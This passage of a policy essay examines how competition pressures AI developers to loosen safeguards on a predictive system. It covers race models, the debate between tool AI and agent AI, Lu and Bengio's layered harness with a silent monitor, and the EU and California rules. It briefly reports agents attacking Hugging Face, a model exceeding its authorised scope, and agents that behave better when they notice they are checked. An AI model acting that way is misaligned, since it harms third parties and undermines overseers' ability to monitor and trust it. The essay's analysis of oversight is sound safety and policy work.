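and if this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With μ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, s is 0.4, so the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. Nobody has made a mistake, since any team that chose to be safer on its own would only lower its expected payoff.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2:

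| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Reducing enmity always lowers the danger, and so does making capability more important relative to risk-taking. Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams but 4.0% with five. Here only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

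More surprisingly, information can increase the risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team lowers its safety just enough to ensure that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. If its lead is Δ and enmity is e, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that can't tell how close the race is lack this reason to cut safety. Sharing information about capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own, but only when both capability and enmity are low. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 67% if they share and 78% if they don't. The risk is lower still if no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

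An honest predictor would be very good at estimating a rival's progress. If two bitter rivals each used one, they could move from the top row of the table to the bottom, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 42%.

These percentages come from a very simple model of a race, not from data on the AI industry. Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions slow a team down, so their results aren't evidence that they do. They also assume that there is a single winner, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers disagree about the risk, and the most optimistic will tend to take the fewest precautions. The model fits a race to build powerful agents better than it fits the sale of predictions, where a loosened safeguard causes harm one answer at a time. The two companies are a better comparison for the sale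 of predictions.

### Tools and agents

An operator can also gain an advantage over competitors by letting its system act. Long before LawZero existed, people argued about whether competition would force developers to do this.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to give powerful AI safe goals. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument that developers could build "tool AI" instead. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. In his terms, a tool calculates which action would score highest and reports it, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Programmers can nearly always build the calculation without the action. Karnofsky thought tool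 AI should be the default assumption about how very capable AI would work.

He considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power ahead of other teams. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of short-sighted greed, and would be unlikely to consult a theory of safe goals. He thought the right response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

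That answer is reasonable if the danger is one reckless programmer, but less so if a company adds agency in small steps that each seem sensible. Karnofsky himself suggests that programmers could give a tool more freedom to collect data over time, and let it skip particular human checks once it was clear that the steps being checked worked as intended. A company under pressure from rivals is likely to reach that conclusion early.

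In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to Karnofsky, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because people want things done, and advice is only a means to that. Having a person approve each action also slows the work, and this matters more as the AI improves. If a predictor takes nine hours on a task and a human reviewer takes one, removing the reviewer saves 10% of the time. If a better predictor takes only one hour, removing the reviewer saves half.

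Gwern's evidence includes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the humans mainly picked among moves the computer suggested. He writes that from about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square.

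He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question will learn more from the same resources. He offers a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool: it can always choose to only answer questions, and it can beat the tool where action helps.

The proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not. It also compares only how well the two perform, not how much harm they might do. The argument about speed is stronger, but its strength depends on the work. In high-frequency trading, waiting a second for a human to approve each order would make the business impossible. In a three-year drug trial, removing a day of human review saves about 0.1% of the time, and few companies would take much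 risk for that. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to always be there.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected highly capable AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a part. Such services could even automate AI research without anyone building a single agent with broad goals. On this view, competition pushes companies to make each service better at its task, and a system that acts outside its task is a worse product. That seems right about what customers want from each service, but they also want someone to connect the services. A program that calls one service after another until it reaches a target is an agent, even if none of the services are.

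So far, developers' behaviour fits Gwern's forecast better than Karnofsky's. The leading companies have built many of their agents from language models that began as text predictors. A reader who commented on Karnofsky's argument had expected this, writing that the technology for a general tool would also be the technology for a general agent, and that people would want agents no less than before. Tools could still be safer, as Karnofsky claimed, but the companies' choices suggest that this was not enough to make them stop at tools.

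Even LawZero faces some of the same pressure to add agency. Its safety argument excludes agentic scaffolds, but in its July 2026 announcement LawZero called agentic extensions "precisely the directions of current research". LawZero relies on keeping any actions in separate code that people can audit, behind the guardrail.

But an auditor could read that code and still not know what the system would do. Suppose a scaffold repeatedly uses the Predictor to find which of 1,000 possible actions is most likely to increase a company's sales, then carries out that action. The program could be a page long and its goal obvious, but the auditor couldn't tell from it whether the system would cut prices or start rumours about a competitor, because that depends on the Predictor's answers. The auditor would have to rely on the guardrail to catch the rumours, and the company decides how strict the guardrail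 is.

Competition also affects the scaffold directly, since a company can remove a human check by deleting a line of code. Two firms might use a Predictor to find and install software patches, with each patch taking the system one minute and a human reviewer 30. For 40 patches, the firm that keeps its reviewer would need more than 20 hours, and the firm that doesn't would need 40 minutes. Customers waiting for a security fix would notice the difference, and most of the faster firm's patches would also be correct. Uber's decision to put one operator in each car instead of two followed a similar logic.

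### Pauses and changed promises in 2026

The leading AI companies have recently given evidence on both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy on when it would stop developing its models, and dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). This is close to the result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leading team is only as careful as its lead allows when every team knows the others' positions.

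One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may just lose its customers to a less careful rival, as happens to the strict company that earns 4 while its rival earns 14. But a promise to be cautious only when caution wouldn't hurt the company much gives the public little protection in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can take that step by itself, but coordinating the pace, which would do more to change the incentives, requires rivals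 to agree.

OpenAI did stop some work without an agreement. Axios reported in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in September, after further incidents. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

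If loosening safeguards always raised profits, as it does in the table, a company would not pause like this. The harm may have begun to fall on OpenAI itself. A model that ignores its limits can embarrass its maker, attract investigators and drive away customers, so the loose option may no longer have been worth 14. What the managers saw may also have frightened them, which the table doesn't account for. The pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't override every other concern, but weaker evidence of lasting restraint, because they came only after incidents and OpenAI could end them when it chose.

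All of these decisions concerned agents, so they apply to honest predictors only by analogy, and the analogy may be too encouraging. The attack on Hugging Face was impossible for OpenAI to miss. A guardrail that released slightly too many answers would probably cause nothing as noticeable. The harm would be spread among people who had never heard of the predictor, and the company that had loosened the guardrail might see only a drop in customer complaints.

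## Which safeguards address each kind of risk?

The kind of risk matters mainly because it determines who should control the safeguard. A criminal who gets around a guardrail and a company that loosens it can cause the same harm, but one safeguard won't stop both. The company can run the check against criminals itself because it wants to keep them out, but it has much less reason to run a strict check on its own sales.

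### LawZero's public interface

LawZero's guardrail checks answers, and Fornasiere and colleagues would also limit the questions the general public can ask. Users could ask only in "fact mode", the phrasing that contextualization reserves for known information. Someone could ask whether a compound breaks down above 80°C, but could not ask the system to continue a chemist's forum post about it. Users also could not ask what an agent would do, because a good prediction of an expert's next step can serve as instructions. A second instance of Scientist AI would estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm and filter out dangerous questions.

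Fornasiere and colleagues report no tests of these limits. The ban on questions about agents would stop a plotter from asking how the generals would respond to a coup, but it would also stop a city from asking how drivers will react to a traffic forecast. Even a patient's survival depends partly on what the doctors do, so LawZero would have to decide how much human behaviour a factual question may involve.

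The filter works better when access rules establish who is asking. Suppose the chance that somebody uses a certain poison this year is one in a million if the system doesn't explain how to keep it stable, and one in 100,000 if it explains this to anyone who asks. Explaining it to anyone adds 2.3 to the log-odds, so a filter that blocks any answer adding more than 1 would withhold it. If only registered hospital laboratories can ask, the chance might rise only to two in a million. That adds 0.7, so the filter would let the laboratories have the answer.

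Now suppose four different operators use this interface.

The first case is a man who wants to make the poison. Filtering at the interface suits this case best, because he controls neither the filter nor its list of harms. He may still split his question into harmless-looking pieces and send them from several accounts, so the filter has to consider his earlier questions. He can also look for a less careful supplier.

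In the second case, a doctor asks whether her patient is having a heart attack, when the real danger is a clot in his lung. Her question is factual, mentions no agent and looks harmless. If the patient's record includes a long flight and a swollen calf, the filter might predict that a reassuring answer would lead her to send him home, where he would die. But if the filter returns only "noprediction", she learns nothing about clots. A scaffold that suggested asking about a clot in the lung would help her far more.

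A tax office asks an AI system how much money each of its three policies would recover. If LawZero ran the filter and had listed wrongful accusations as a harm, the filter might block the answer. But the office would probably run its own copy of the system instead of using the public interface, and its own list of harms might mention only fraud.

The last operator is a firm that sells access and sets the threshold itself. If it raises α from 1 to 2, the interface looks the same to outsiders, and customers notice only that the system refuses them less often.

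A filter can't constrain an operator who controls its settings, because the operator can raise the threshold until a blocked answer passes. A more accurate Predictor doesn't prevent this, since the operator can set the threshold above whatever risk it estimates.

A filter that the operator controls can still be useful. Hospitals lock up morphine even though their own staff hold the keys, because the lock prevents careless mistakes and gives people time to think. An operator's filter can restrain hurried employees in the same way, especially if changing it takes two signatures and leaves a record. It won't restrain an operator that has decided it wants an answer the filter blocks. In that case, someone who doesn't share the operator's goal has to control the filter.

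### Checking the question and the rule

The doctor's hospital wants the safeguard to work because it wants her patients to live, so it can run useful checks itself. The easiest is to have somebody review the question before anyone relies on the answer.

A reviewer at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have used the hospital's own records to check whether two patients with the same predicted costs were equally ill. A reviewer at a tax office would also check which outcomes the ranking's objective leaves out and how much weight it gives to the rest. If the objective gives no weight to wrongful accusations, the reviewer can spot this more easily on a one-page form than in a program.

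Reviewers catch only the problems they think of. An operator can also ignore reviewers who work for it, as managers at the Dutch tax office ignored their legal adviser's memo.

A trial can catch problems that nobody thought of, provided it tests the decision rule as well as the forecasts. The hospital that stopped treating patients with a 40% chance of survival would have seen its predictor get better at distinguishing patients who lived from those who died. A trial would instead assign some patients at random to the new rule, treat the others as before, and compare survival between the two groups. It would also show the effects of doctors trusting the system too much, because they would be using it in their ordinary work.

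If the rule cut survival from 40% to 10%, a trial with about 40 patients in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standard. The rule would cause about 12 extra deaths in the trial, which is a strong reason to review the question first and to stop the trial as soon as the harm is clear.

Rare harms are much harder to find. If a rule doubled the risk of death from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the trial would need roughly 31,000 patients in each group to detect the increase. A trial can also miss harm that appears only when many operators follow the same rule. If one of the twenty companies tested its plan to pump more water, the water level would barely change, and the plan would pass. Nobody can run a randomised trial to test whether a missile-finding predictor leads to war.

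### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reports can reveal hazards missing from the Predictor's evidence. For example, after the first workers fall ill from a new solvent, their cases can be included in the Predictor's next round of training.

Reports are less useful when no single event looks wrong. In the earlier example, a payment rule leads hospitals to send home patients with undetected clots. The deaths match the forecasts, and no doctor has anything unusual to report. Someone has to add up the cases across hospitals to see the payment rule's effect.

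Lu and Bengio make a similar point about AI incidents in general. No single organisation or country sees enough failures and near misses to identify every new risk, so they want countries to record evidence in a common form. Trusted organisations could then pool the findings while protecting privacy and trade secrets. That would help with the clots if the common form covered both how the system behaved and what people did with its answers.

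### Several layers of checks

Lu and Bengio's September 2026 proposal combines many safeguards in one design. People set the system's goals and limits, decide which harms are unacceptable and which decisions need human approval, and choose the risk thresholds. A scaffold then plans and proposes actions. Another piece of software, the harness, controls which information, tools and network connections the system can use.

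Before an important action, the harness collects evidence from the Predictor, ordinary software checks and independent verifiers. For example, it may check whether the target is the one the system was told to work on. The harness can then allow the action, add restrictions, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

A capable agent might behave better when it notices that it is being checked, so Lu and Bengio add a silent monitor. The monitor receives copies of the system's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel and sends its findings by a separate route to an independent person or an outside control.

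Much of this would add little to a Predictor that only answers questions, since it has no tools to misuse and, if LawZero is right, nothing to hide. It matters more as an operator adds agency to the scaffold. Lu and Bengio designed the separate reporting route to monitor an AI, but it could also help with the firm that sets its own threshold, if the reports included the guardrail's settings and went to a regulator.

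Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss one harmful action in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three use the same list of harms, and the people who wrote it left out wrongful accusations, every wrongful accusation gets through, because none of the checks covers the people who write the list.

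The table matches these safeguards and the joint measures discussed below to the causes of harm. It leaves out misalignment, which the Predictor's training is supposed to prevent.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Accident | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on questions, and a harm filter | Stops many outsiders | Rarely spots a wrong question | The operator can loosen it under pressure |
| Review of the question and objective | Little effect | Catches wrong questions and forgotten harms | Can expose a bad target but not change it |
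| Trial of the decision rule | Little effect | Catches large or common harms | Misses harm that takes many operators |
| Incident reports | Help after the first case | Reveal hazards missing from the evidence | Help if someone pools them |
| Layered checks | Limit what an intruder can do | Catch some errors before anyone acts | Help if an outsider sees the settings |
| Common thresholds and outside auditors | Leave fewer careless suppliers | Catch some errors | Change the incentives of all rivals at once |

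### What the EU's AI Act would require

The European Union's AI Act covers predictors as well as agents. The definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes any machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", works out how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition names predictions, and answering questions accurately is an objective in the ordinary sense of the word, though a lawyer might argue that a predictor without goals has no objectives.

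The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells access to a Predictor is a provider, and a hospital that buys access is a deployer.

#### Misuse without malice

The Act uses "misuse" in a sense close to the everyday one, which includes honest mistakes. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. According to the European Commission's *Recital 65* page, this covers "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, if a provider sells survival forecasts to help hospitals plan how many beds they need, and hospitals predictably use them to ration treatment, that is foreseeable misuse under the Act even though nobody means any harm.

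The definition depends on the intended purpose, which the provider writes. If a provider says its Predictor is for "answering factual questions", almost no question falls outside that purpose. The provider of a high-risk system would still have to consider the foreseeable risks of intended use. But according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, these include only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. The provider could warn hospitals that a forecast of 40% assumes treatment, but it could not change how the health authority pays them.

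Article 9 also requires providers to test a high-risk system against measures that suit its intended purpose. A program whose stated purpose is to predict costs could do well on such a test by predicting them accurately.

#### Oversight by people

Under the human oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal effects of this unusual attempt to remove a human bias by law.

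Awareness may not help much, since planted errors misled doctors in the Pakistani trial even after a course on using AI. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a cure for everything.

The Act has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each person overlooks one false match in five, and they work independently, both will overlook only one in 25. Hospitals could adopt the same rule for their most dangerous decisions, but it wouldn't fix a bad target, because two tax office caseworkers would confirm each other's demands for repayment.

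#### What operators would have to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties that come closest to addressing harms caused by well-meaning operators. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions, choose overseers with the competence and authority to intervene, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think even correct use may be dangerous, it must stop using the system and alert the provider and the authorities.

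It must also report serious incidents immediately. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to a death or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This applies even if the system did not malfunction, so a correct forecast that led a doctor to make a fatal decision could qualify.

Public authorities must also register their high-risk systems and, before first using one, assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. This assessment is the closest the Act comes to a review of the objective. A tax office would have to consider the families it might wrongly accuse, but it could complete the assessment without changing its target.

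These duties depend on what people use the Predictor for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits and the sorting of emergency patients, so they would cover both the tax office and the doctor's hospital. A Predictor sold for general questions would not be high-risk in itself, but an organisation that put it to a high-risk use could take on the provider's duties.

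The Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, or to those developed solely for scientific research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces these exemptions. A defence ministry's missile-finding predictor is therefore exempt. The Act also places no deployer's duties on people who use AI privately at home, so the criminal law has to deal with someone who uses it there to plan a poisoning.

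#### The position in December 2026

The high-risk duties described above do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards. The prohibitions that began on 2 December 2026 cover sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, so they have little relevance to a predictor.

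The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as having systemic risk by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. A powerful Predictor could exceed that threshold with or without goals.

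Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from people's use of the model, as the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* makes clear. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that providers who sign the code must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
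- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The list closely resembles the old split between misalignment and misuse. Loss of control mainly concerns misaligned AI, and the other three risks mainly concern what people would do with AI. "Systemic" risk here means risk with large effects that are tied to the abilities of the most advanced models, which is different from structural risk. Providers must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so a careful provider could include operator error and competitive pressure.

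A Predictor without goals should do well in an assessment of loss-of-control risk, which its provider would still have to carry out. Weapons and cyberattacks would remain serious concerns because an honest Predictor is good at judging which plans will work. The risk of manipulation would depend partly on the scaffold, which might choose among several self-confirming forecasts. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* page lists a model's autonomy and its access to tools among the factors that affect systemic risk. Both should count in the Predictor's favour until somebody builds an agent around it.

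The code partly addresses the problem of firms setting their own risk thresholds. Each company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must justify its criteria and notify the EU's AI Office of its safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The Omnibus also gave the office new powers to inspect companies and to fine them up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These powers cover only some AI systems, including certain ones built on general-purpose models.

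Signatories must also report serious incidents. According to the law firm BCLP, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A guardrail that is slightly too loose would probably cause neither.

### California's narrower law

California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers signed in September 2025, relies more on public disclosure. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

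The law concerns catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by a model, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

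SB 53 would cover a Predictor without goals mostly through its clause about weapons. It would not cover the payment rule that causes 199 deaths a year, because the patients die one at a time and no model does anything on the law's list. SB 53 is narrower here than the EU's AI Act, which would apply to the hospital as a deployer.

SB 53 could still help competing companies keep a promise to stay strict, because each could see when the other changes its policy. But a published framework may be much less specific than a guardrail's setting, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a quarter of what the company in the earlier example gained by loosening its guardrail.

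### What rivals have to do together

If companies agreed on a common threshold, α, they would also need to agree on the list of harms. One company might define the harmful event as the poisoning of ten people, and another as the poisoning of 10,000. Both could truthfully say that their threshold was 1, although the second would release many answers that the first withheld.

An inspector could check this without reading any code by sending both companies the same questions. Suppose a company has secretly loosened its guardrail and now answers 30% of the questions it ought to refuse. If the inspector sends ten such questions, the company has a 97% chance of answering at least one. The test works only if the company can't recognise the inspector's questions and treat them more strictly than a customer's. Checking logs of customers' real questions would be harder to cheat, but would require strong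 privacy rules.

Even with a common threshold and strict guardrails, the twenty companies could together drain the underground water source, so they need a limit on their total use. If the source can spare 20 million litres a year, each company could get one million, and its Predictor could estimate whether a plan would exceed that share.

An outside auditor is most useful if it can refuse permission. An auditor that can only write a report leaves the decision with the company, much as OpenAI could end its 2026 pauses when it chose. It also matters who picks the auditor. If each company hires its own, lenient auditors will get more business, so auditors will face the same competitive pressure as the companies. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors and paying them from a fund that all the companies contribute to.

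Governments have no regulator above them, and it is harder to verify how they use a Predictor. Satellites can detect missiles, but questions put to a Predictor leave no trace outside the building. Rivals may find it easier to limit the equipment a Predictor would need to locate missile submarines, such as underwater drones and sensors near their patrol areas, since they could count at least some of it. A cheating government might hide a few drones, but a few would not be enough to find every submarine.

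### Cost, evasion and control over access

These measures cost money, and some lawyers think Europe already demands too much. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while giving Brussels more time. If she is right, companies will face the same excessive demands in 2027 that they would have faced in 2026.

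Extra checks can also block useful answers. Suppose two auditors must both approve each new use of a Predictor, and each wrongly refuses one good use in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they will block 19% of good uses, some of which might have saved lives. It therefore makes sense to require outside approval for a few dangerous uses and rely on cheaper reviews for the rest. The EU's code makes some allowance for cost by letting small companies, which could include a Predictor's developer, comply in simpler ways.

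Evasion may be the more serious problem in the next few years. The high-risk rules will cover older systems only if their design changes significantly after the new dates, although systems for public authorities will have to comply eventually. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes a warning from Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, that a hiring system put on the market before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. That gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early. Whether the rules cover an older Predictor will depend largely on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

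A company can also move its risky business to a country outside the agreement. The EU's Act applies to foreign companies if people use the output in the EU, but it can't stop customers outside the EU from buying from a company that has moved. Regulators need enough skilled staff to notice any of this. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

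The last objection is that somebody has to decide who may use the Predictor. If a government licenses users, it can favour its friends and keep the best answers from its opponents. An auditor with the power to refuse may also be bribed or threatened. Dividing these powers would help. One body could license users, another could audit guardrails, and courts could hear appeals from people refused access.

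A public interface would also help, because citizens who can ask their own questions depend less on what officials choose to tell them. But under LawZero's proposed limits, a journalist could ask whether a dam was safe, though not whether the president was likely to ignore the next election.
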